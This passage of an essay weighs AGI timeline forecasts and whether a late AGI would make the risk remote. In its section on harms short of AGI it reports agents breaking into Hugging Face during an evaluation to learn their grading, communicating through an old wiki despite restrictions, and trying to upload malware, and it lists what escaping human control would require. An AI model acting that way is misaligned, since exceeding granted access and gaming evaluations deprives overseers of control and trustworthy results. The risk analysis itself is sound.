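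Most of the disagreement is about the technical steps, since the first five alone give about 1%. The lowest estimate, for cost, is based on the assumption that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵, which a single advanced chip can match. With Carlsmith's figure, the cost step would be close to certain, and the final answer would rise to about 2.5%. Since changing one disputed input can multiply the answer by six, the estimate is not a good basis for 99.6% confidence.

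Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate is also for a very demanding milestone. They require cheap AGI, including robots, to be at work on a large scale by 2043, so a superhuman system that was expensive to run would not count. They also set aside scenarios in which a superintelligence harms humanity with a single act, where cost hardly matters. Their estimate is therefore not the chance of dangerous AI by 2043, and they said that AGI was worth worrying about now.

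### A missing ingredient

Many people who are confident of a late date point to something that current models lack. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that models carry "anthropogenic debt", meaning that people provide the architecture, the training data and a well-structured problem, which leaves the machine only simple computations. On this view, neither current models nor foreseeable ones can become AGI, because they lack the autonomy to structure problems for themselves.

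This is a reasonable description of a weakness that models still have in open-ended research, but we can't use it to estimate a date unless we also know how hard the weakness is to fix.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, tries to put numbers on the search in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. On this rule, the chance that the wait ends within the next m years is

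m / (t + m)

Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago, so the chance of another advance that large is 25% within three years (3/(9 + 3)) and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to sixteen years ago, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within a little over five years. So AGI may not be decades away, even if it needs a new paradigm.

The formula is Davidson's with p set to 1, so it includes no initial doubt about how hard the problem is. That is more reasonable for advances as large as those the field has already made than for AGI itself. The greater weakness is that the next large advance may not be the one AGI needs, or may be only one of several. Alexander also has to assume that developers could use a new idea quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks developers spent most of that time building larger models, which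 they have now done.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with many sceptics that dangerous AI will need a different paradigm, but thinks that researchers could take that paradigm from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of work. He calls this belief unusual, and it is hard to reconcile with the enormous effort that language models have taken. Still, his example shows that people can agree that a new paradigm is needed and disagree completely about how much warning we will get.

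Experts have misjudged how close a breakthrough was, even in their own projects. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives two examples. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one three years later. The cases are hand-picked, and people who expected nuclear fusion power by now made the opposite mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty, not that experts' estimates are always too late.

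### Yudkowsky's challenge

The same essay describes a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

One answer was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the prediction that this would not be possible within two years held up well. The other was about Winograd schemas, pronoun puzzles like Veres's sentence about the dog and the cat. AI systems were then getting 50% to 60% right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% in that time. A few months later the best result was about 70%, and models reached roughly 90% in 2019, around the end of the two years or soon after.

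Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's long-term forecasts did not come from any model of how AI would progress. That is a little unfair, because finding the least impressive impossible feat requires searching through a great many feats, which few people can do on stage. Long-term forecasts also don't always depend on short-term ones. For example, climate scientists can predict warming over decades without knowing next month's weather.

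Climate scientists can be confident in long-range forecasts because they understand what drives warming and have measured it for a long time. Someone who is sure that AGI is thirty years away needs a comparable understanding of AI, and should be able to say, after some thought, what AI won't be able to do in the next few years. A similar test is equally useful for people who expect AGI soon, who can name the most impressive thing they are very confident AI *will* do within two years.

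Some confident sceptics have named a test of progress towards AGI. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, for example, treats the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as a low bar. Its author wrote that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI, several years of low scores would show slow progress or none, and even 100% would not show that a system was an AGI. Models have since reached 95.8%. By the author's standard this is progress, so the forecast should become at least slightly less confident.

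### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

In July 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published a written debate, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski had put the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50% to 60%, while Benson-Tilsen put it at around 1% or less. Benson-Tilsen asked how anyone could be so confident and set out his own reasoning in five steps.

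1. General intelligence probably requires several new ideas about algorithms.
2. A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. We have no strong evidence that researchers already have most of the ideas.
4. So we should be very uncertain about the date, though current progress makes an early one somewhat more likely.
5. Great uncertainty means spreading probability over a long period.

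Demski accepted that new ideas were necessary but expected them to be easier to find. He pointed out that people are much more likely to find such ideas when they are looking for them. AI companies had also changed their methods when progress required it, adding training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, which is about one large change every two years.

Someone who had attended an earlier discussion between them compared this to whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a fix for each weakness of language models, but another would always appear, so he needed a general theory of intelligence to be confident. Demski replied that this is a good argument about safety, where the first mistake with a superintelligence could leave no second chance, but a poor one about capabilities, where researchers who fail can try again. They also need to fix weaknesses only until AI is good enough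 at AI research to help with the rest.

Much of the debate was about whether past progress predicts future progress. Demski compared AI to water rising quickly behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water came from another dam upstream, which was now fully open. He meant that models had improved by absorbing a vast amount of human writing, which developers could do only once. He also compared the trend to a carriage pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight. That trend is no reason to think horses will eventually pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but the later gains came from other inventions.

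Demski answered that the first burst of progress would set off a second. In his view, AI research had always had too few people to try out ideas. A professor's plan for an AI system could take students thirty years to build, and coding models might cut that to weeks. Even a model with no originality could then combine every good idea that people had already published.

Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would help much. He thought most researchers never have the kind of idea that is needed, and a genius has only a few in a lifetime, so spare time would not produce many more. He also thought companies were mostly working on the wrong things, so doing that work three times as fast would do little good. He did not expect models to learn from text how to make discoveries, because mathematicians publish their results and leave out nearly all of their failed attempts. Demski thought training on problems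 whose solutions can be checked could fill this gap, because a model that kept getting better at proofs would eventually have to invent useful abstractions as it worked.

They also disagreed about the shape of the forecast. Demski's yearly probability of AGI fell sharply after 2030, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power for much longer. Benson-Tilsen asked why AGI should need only as much computing power as companies can afford by 2030, and not considerably more. Demski answered that the drop mainly reflected slower growth, and only partly what another five years without AGI would suggest about current methods. He added that larger training runs alone would give no more than a 10% chance of AGI by 2030.

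Near the end, Demski went through the next few years. He expected that, at the current pace, people would find only one or two more major changes in training before AI had to start contributing its own ideas. He wasn't sure that those changes would be enough and lowered his estimate to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen still saw no justification for that figure. He said one would want to have seen a working example of AGI's core elements before predicting AGI within a few years, and he didn't think language models were such an example.

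Events since then have favoured Demski on the points anyone can check. He had asked readers to imagine a world two years later in which AI coding and mathematics mostly "just work", and much of that had happened within about sixteen months. If METR is right, AI has also sped up AI research considerably, but Benson-Tilsen could still say this is the wrong kind of research. None of the three feats he said would count as evidence against his view has clearly happened, so their central disagreement remains.

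Benson-Tilsen's five steps are a good argument against 60%, but they don't support 1%. Davidson's formula, counting calendar years with p at 1/300, gives about 1.3% for the five years from 2025, before any adjustment for language models. Getting 0.5% to 1% requires starting with a p of roughly 1/900 to 1/400 and making no upward adjustment for anything AI has done. Benson-Tilsen says in the fourth step that there should be some adjustment.

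In the comments, a reader who also doubted short timelines said they would put the chance of one above 75% if models could do realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Seven months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on METR's tasks. Whether this met the reader's condition depends on whether METR's tasks count as realistic, because in October 2026 agents inside OpenAI were still failing more than half of the 2- to 4-hour tasks that staff gave them.

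### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

Benson-Tilsen and Demski had seen the same models and read many of the same papers. Bayes's rule explains how they could still disagree so much without either making a logical mistake. The rule is simplest when written in odds, where a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19.

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if AGI is near ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

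Suppose a result is five times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 5% probability that AGI is near moves to 21% (odds of 5 to 19), and someone who starts at 50% moves to 83% (odds of 5 to 1). Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 45 to 62 percentage points.

The same rule applies to evidence against an early date. If Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for an employee were five times as likely with AGI far off as with AGI near, someone who was 90% sure of an early date should lower their confidence to 64%.

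People also disagree about the ratio itself. Demski would probably say that the mathematical proofs of 2026 were much more likely if AGI is near than if it is far. Benson-Tilsen would put the ratio closer to one, because he takes such feats partly as a sign that the tasks needed less generality than people had thought. Forecasters can make such disagreements easier to settle by writing down, before a result comes in, how likely they think it is if AGI is near and if it is far.

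No evidence can raise a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Someone who gives AGI no chance of arriving before 2043 has therefore committed to ignoring any evidence that it will arrive sooner.

### Relying on other people's judgment

Most people can't assess these arguments themselves and have to rely on experts. Even experts rely on one another. Demski admitted that for years his forecast had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo.

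Deferring to people who know more is sensible, but it is easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose you think AGI within some period is 10% likely, and three respected forecasters tell you it is near. If their opinions are independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of three, the combined ratio is 27 and your estimate should rise to 75%. If all three are repeating the same report, the combined ratio is still three and your estimate should rise to 25%.

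Several of the forecasts of November 2026 rely on METR's report on Anthropic, so there is a real danger of counting the same evidence more than once. Sceptics can make the same mistake when they treat each researcher who repeats a well-known argument about what language models lack as a separate piece of evidence.

Selection and incentives can also bias expert forecasts. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work at an AI company or spend their careers on AI risk, so those who think about AGI most will tend to give early dates whether or not the evidence supports them. Company staff may gain financially from the belief that AGI is close. Academics who have spent decades on other methods have a reason to hope that language models will fail.

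Yudkowsky's essay gives one reason to listen to company staff anyway. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else knows less of what is needed. A commenter on the essay agreed, but pointed out that a lack of visible progress is still evidence, though weak, that there is none. This evidence is weaker when companies publish less, and they now keep a lot of their research secret.

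Asking experts for their reasons is usually better than averaging their predicted dates. A forecaster who has seen unpublished results or done the relevant experiments adds much more new information than one who has read the same public reports as everyone else.

### What extreme confidence costs

The logarithmic score is a standard way to grade probability forecasts. If you gave probability q to what happened, your penalty is −log₂ q bits. On average, you do best by stating the probability you really believe.

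| Stated chance of AGI by some date | Penalty if it arrives | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Unbounded | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.001 bits | 10 bits |

Lowering a forecast from 10% to 0.1% reduces its logarithmic penalty by about 0.15 bits if AGI doesn't arrive and increases it by about 6.6 bits if it does. This lowers the expected penalty only if the true chance is below about 2.2%. The essay that put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand would receive a penalty of more than 10 bits if AGI arrived by then, and would score almost no better than a forecast of 1% if it didn't. Veres's forecast of nearly zero for 2043 has the same problem. So does a 99.9% forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030, which would receive a similarly large penalty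 if it didn't.

Superforecasters have already received a smaller penalty of this kind. They gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and lost 5.4 bits when it did. Experts gave it 8.6% and lost 3.5 bits.

Very low and very high probabilities are also hard to justify because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method, which gives a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, has a 90% chance of being sound. Suppose also that if it is flawed, the chance is 20%, which is within the 10% to 45% range that the contest's judges gave. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%. The possibility of a flaw contributes 2 percentage points of that, so making the method's ten estimates more precise would hardly change the total.

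A wide forecast avoids large penalties. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Under logarithmic scoring, each of these three predictions can lose at most two bits. That limit doesn't make the forecast right, and anyone who knew the date would score better with a narrower one.

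A forecaster who starts from the base rates of 2.6% and 16% for AGI within ten years needs strong evidence to be confident either way. To become 95% sure that AGI will arrive in that time, the forecaster needs evidence that is 100 to 700 times as likely if it will as if it won't. To lower the probability to 0.1%, the forecaster needs evidence that is 27 to 190 times as likely if it won't as if it will.

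No single result published so far seems strong enough to justify confidence in an early or late date. A model that learned an unfamiliar job over several months and became as good as an experienced employee would come closest to justifying confidence in an early date, because that would be very surprising if AGI were decades away. Confidence in a late date would require several years in which companies kept increasing their spending but their models got no better at such jobs.

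## Whether a distant AGI would make the risk distant

Someone could reasonably conclude from models' poor judgment and lack of lasting memory that AGI is probably decades away. But that distance would mean nobody has to worry yet only if both people can prepare in the time available and AI can't do serious harm until it matches human cognition.

### Preparing in time

To judge whether there is enough time to prepare, we need to know how likely AGI is to arrive before safeguards are ready. That depends on the forecast probability of early arrival, which a median date doesn't show.

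Take a forecaster who puts the median date for AGI 25 years from now, with a 15% chance that it arrives within 10 years. Suppose that adequate safeguards will take 15 years. They might include dependable ways to control AI agents, laws and inspectors to make companies use them, and a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. If the probability of AGI rises in a straight line from 15% in year 10 to 50% in year 25, the chance that it arrives within 15 years is

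15% + (5/15) × 35% ≈ 27%

So a forecaster who thinks AGI is probably 25 years away should also put the chance that it arrives before the safeguards at more than 25%, even if work on them starts today. A smooth log-normal curve through the same two points gives 28%, so the result doesn't depend on using a straight line. Each year of delay in starting the work adds a little over two percentage points to the risk.

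| Work on safeguards starts | Safeguards are ready | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 15 | 27% |
| In 5 years | Year 20 | 38% |
| In 10 years | Year 25 | 50% |

AGI might turn out well even without safeguards, so these figures are not the chances of a disaster. Suppose it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without them and a 1% chance with them. Starting now rather than in ten years would then lower the risk by 23% × 9%, or about 2 percentage points, which is a large reduction for a global catastrophe.

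A sceptic with the same median could avoid this conclusion by ruling out AGI for the next 20 years. Waiting five years to start would then do no harm. But ruling it out requires confidence that is hard to justify, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, who does not favour early dates, gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039.

Cryptographers have reasoned this way about quantum computers, which could one day break much of the encryption on the internet. The mathematician Michele Mosca's rule is that there is already a problem if

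x + y > z

where x is how many years today's secrets must stay secret, y is how many years it will take to replace the encryption, and z is how many years remain until a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Nobody knew z. The US standards agency NIST still asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, and the US government aimed to complete most of the switch by 2035. That is nearly twenty years of work against a machine that nobody had built when it began.

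Preparing early is harder for AI safety than the comparison with cryptography suggests. Cryptographers knew which calculations a quantum computer would be good at, whereas safeguards designed for AGI in 1990 would have been for the wrong kind of system. Researchers also need capable agents to test many methods of control, so they can't do all of the work early. But laws, treaties and trained inspectors depend less on the details of the technology, and governments can't produce them quickly.

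AI might shorten the 15 years by doing some of the research. But as long as models are bad at evaluating safety proposals, their help may speed up AGI more than it speeds up the safeguards.

### Harm from systems short of AGI

The title of one essay by Csaba Veres puts the chance of AGI by 2043 at zero, but Veres thought that AI could already destroy us if somebody let it control nuclear weapons. Veres called the question of when AI will match human cognition "to a large extent orthogonal" to when it will be that dangerous.

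The harm a system can do depends on what people let it control as well as on its abilities. This is true of any machine, since even one that flipped coins would be dangerous if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, writes that the evaluator Vals saw leading models pick civilians, ambulances and a real Iranian school as military targets in simulated combat. If an army let such a model choose real targets, people would die because of its poor judgment, and poor judgment is one of the usual reasons for thinking AGI is far away.

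In other cases from 2026, the danger came from what models do well. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known one. Hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

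OpenAI agents also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software to it, and Anthropic has had loss-of-control incidents too. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, security practitioners mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. The AI safety community largely blames a failure to give agents the right aims, which it expects to become harder to fix as agents learn to reason covertly. Either way, the agents needed persistence, hacking skill and an internet connection, and their lack of lasting memory did not prevent the break-ins.

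AI systems have also found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Finding such flaws helps defenders who can fix them quickly, but attackers with similar systems may find them first.

AI can also change people's opinions in conversation, though the size of the effect varies a lot. Suppose a propagandist had a chatbot covertly argue against users' opinions of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Users might not notice, but a few passing remarks might not be enough to change their minds.

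An open argument might have more effect, but the propagandist would have to get people to sit through it. Still, an AI system can hold millions of conversations at once without being an AGI.

Kornbluh also reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as would-be attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. An attacker would still need materials, skill and the will to carry out such a plan, so the test shows that AI removes one of several obstacles.

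### How these harms differ from loss of control

When a terrorist uses a chatbot, a person chooses the harm and the AI is a tool. In the break-ins, agents did things their developers had not wanted, but people found out and could stop them. Losing control to an AGI would mean people could not stop it. Apollo Research, a safety lab, grades loss of control by how severe it is and how long it lasts, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". The break-ins seem to be deviations, the lowest grade.

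They are therefore weak evidence that a takeover is near. To escape human control for good, a system would have to hide what it was doing, keep copies running on computers its developers could not reach, and steal or pay for computing power. It would also have to adapt for months as people tried to shut it down, and poor judgment and a lack of lasting memory would make that harder. A sceptic can fairly say that those gaps reduce the risk of takeover while they last.

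But the list covers much less than the full range of human cognitive work. A system that was superb at hacking and competent at planning might be able to do everything on the list and still be a poor manager or editor. It would not count as an AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and it would fall even further short of Benson-Tilsen's, which requires a system to change the world through its own discoveries. So a late date for AGI on a demanding definition is only a rough guide to when people could lose control of an AI.

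### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case for treating AI as less alarming. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without anyone having to think of them as a separate species.

In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan divides AI's route to economic impact into four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, the first users try them out, and finally organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades. Factory owners who simply replaced their steam engines with electric generators did not get the large savings they expected. It took about 40 years to develop the assembly-line layout, which made good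 use of having power available anywhere in the building.

In software engineering, for example, Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made coding and debugging instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, engineers would finish their projects about 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan also found that over about two years in which models' accuracy rose sharply, their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He expects people to remain in charge of AI, much as a crane operator controls the machine that does the lifting.

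Supporters of this view can point to how people use AI now, which *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) calls the most normal adoption imaginable, and even boring. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects on jobs are slow, but not about safety.

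Slow adoption of AI reduces the risk to safety much less than the risk to jobs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so the break-in didn't depend on any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Defenders often have to wait, and a hospital that takes years to replace its software will also take years to install better protection. Slow adoption can therefore make misuse more dangerous.

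For misuse, they rely instead on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They would pay people to report security flaws, help schools and power companies test their defences with AI, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting access to capable models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and AI requires no similarly scarce material. They also worry that to enforce restrictions, governments would have to keep extending their powers over what people may build and publish.

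This is a good argument for resilience, but it gives no reason to wait. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that governments have done too little. The measures work better against some dangers than others. Screening DNA orders stops a terrorist regardless of which model they used, while better defences might only slow down a system looking for weaknesses in all of them at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their view in September, after the break-ins. They wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could improve. They now call for urgent investment in controlling agents, and for laws that make companies liable for what their agents do. They still think extra money is better spent on control, which means limiting what an agent can do whatever its aims are, than on alignment,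 which means giving it the right aims.

They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". Agents' bad behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. If small failures always come first, people will have a chance to respond before a large one.

A warning is enough only if it leaves time to act on it. If safeguards take 15 years, as in the example, a failure that shocked governments into action five years before AGI would come ten years too late, unless the emergency made them work three times as fast. The hypothesis may also hold less well for future agents that are better at concealment, since people can't respond to failures they don't see.

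The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the original essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Two of the other disputed claims bear directly on whether distance matters. These are that we can label some risks "speculative" and then give them a low priority, and that we should put off preparing for a risk because it isn't immediate.

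Narayanan and Kapoor's list *At a glance* includes an essay titled *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. That is a fair criticism of the 15% and 10% in the example above, which are assumptions. But a government that decides to wait is also relying on a low estimate of the probability, which is no more reliable.

Narayanan says the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI improving itself. He thinks superintelligence would not follow automatically even if AI built its own successors, because medical trials would still take years and long-range weather forecasts would still be impossible. Those limits are real, but they don't apply to writing malicious software. The main question, even for someone who accepts the framework, is how likely a discontinuity is, and METR's finding that AI is already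 speeding up its own development makes one harder to dismiss.

### Whether distant risks crowd out present ones

Others accept that AGI could be dangerous but want attention to go to other problems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers have limited resources and should first address more urgent harms. Julian Togelius, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA*, calls AGI a convenient fiction and is more worried about a society that hands so much thinking to AI that it leaves "very little room for human excellence".

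Money and staff are limited, so work on AGI risk can displace work on present harms. A regulator with ten technical experts has to choose how to divide them between biased hiring software and the control of agents. If AGI were certainly fifty years away, the hiring software should usually take priority.

Talk of distant risks may not make people care less about present ones. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its current harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about current harms, which still concerned them more. The study measured opinions rather than budgets, so it doesn't rule out that the two kinds of risk compete for funding inside a government agency or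 a charity.

Many measures address both present harms and future risks. Mandatory incident reporting, outside inspections and liability for what agents do would help against reckless agents now and more capable ones later. Theoretical work on aligning a superintelligence has less overlap, since it does nothing for someone whom an algorithm has unfairly denied a loan. The argument that attention to AGI risk displaces attention to present harms is strongest for this kind of work.

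Critics also suspect the motives behind the warnings. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. *AI is not normal technology*, however, suggests that the calmer view appeals to people mainly because they want it to be true. Both suspicions may be justified. Motives are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't make it false, since a company can profit from a correct warning. Companies can also profit from telling regulators that the danger is remote.

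### Disputing the speed but not the direction

Dan Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He is responding to people who expect that, within a few years, AI will automate most AI research, then become far more capable than any person, and then transform the world extremely rapidly. Each prediction is about the speed and scale of change as well as its direction.

A responsible sceptic in this sense accepts that progress has been fast, doesn't deny what AI can already do, and doesn't assume that machines can never match the human mind. Williams is sceptical partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a prediction of the largest and fastest change in human history is an extraordinary claim. He thinks the best sceptical arguments leave the expected direction of change the same and show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence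 weaker and more uneven, and the effects on society more gradual.

He also concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, so sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right. He thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He therefore differs from someone who makes the argument from distance, although both may give the same median date.

But direction alone doesn't make a risk urgent. Astronomers agree that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and nobody needs to act on that this century. Williams's conclusion depends on the disagreement being about years or decades, which is also how long preparation takes. If AI transforms the world over thirty years instead of three, as a responsible sceptic might expect, governments that use the time can prepare properly.

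### Planning for an early or a late arrival

People who agree that the risk deserves attention now still disagree about which dates to plan for. Some recommend planning for the whole range, because many forecasters whose median date is early still give late dates a substantial probability. Founding a research field, training students or writing a book can take more than five years to produce results, but a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the world within five years reduces the expected value of such a project by only about a fifth. If AGI arrives late, the leading companies and the sources of chips may also be different, so plans that suit 2026 may be useless by then. And if specialists in AI risk stake their reputation on an early date that passes, people may stop listening to them.

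Others want most of the effort to go towards preparing for an early arrival. They argue that less will be ready if AGI comes soon, so the danger will be greater and each piece of work will matter more. The world will also look much as it does now, which makes it easier to see what would help. They expect this work to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, but think work aimed at a late arrival tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

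A simple comparison shows where they part. Suppose a quick project does 1 unit of good whenever AGI arrives, and a slow one does 2 units, but only if AGI takes more than five years. Let p be the chance that AGI comes within five years, and let k be how many times more valuable a unit of good is in that case. The expected values are

quick project: pk + (1 − p)

slow project: 2(1 − p)

| Chance of AGI within five years (p) | Extra value of early work (k) | Quick project | Slow project |
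|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If the chance of AGI within five years is 20%, the quick project is better only if early work is more than four times as valuable. If the chance is 50%, it is better if early work is at all more valuable. Two people who disagree only about the next five years can therefore reasonably choose different projects. Whether they put the median at 2040 or 2060 need not change either choice. Society can also fund both kinds of project, and the return on each will fall as more people take it up.

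Some measures would help whenever AGI arrives. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments build the capacity to oversee AI before they know what it will be able to do, on the assumption that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Skilled officials and a working system for reporting incidents would still be useful if it took thirty years. They cost money in the meantime, but much less than an emergency programme would.

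Some campaigners think too much effort goes into AI safety research and too little into gaining time. In the worked example, shifting the whole AGI forecast five years later would cut the chance that AGI arrives before the safeguards are ready from 27% to 15%. Finishing the safeguards five years sooner would have the same effect. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that a way to slow the technology and give people more time would likely be good, but that no coordinated global slowdown exists.

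Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to restricting models would also apply to a slowdown, since other developers can catch up within months and enforcement would have to become steadily stricter. A slowdown would probably need an agreement between the United States and China. Patel concludes from Kokotajlo and Erdil's conversation that the US should stop antagonising China if it thinks a global treaty will be necessary. Such a treaty could take many years to agree, so governments that might want one in the 2040s have a reason to start negotiating long before anyone can tell whether AGI is close.
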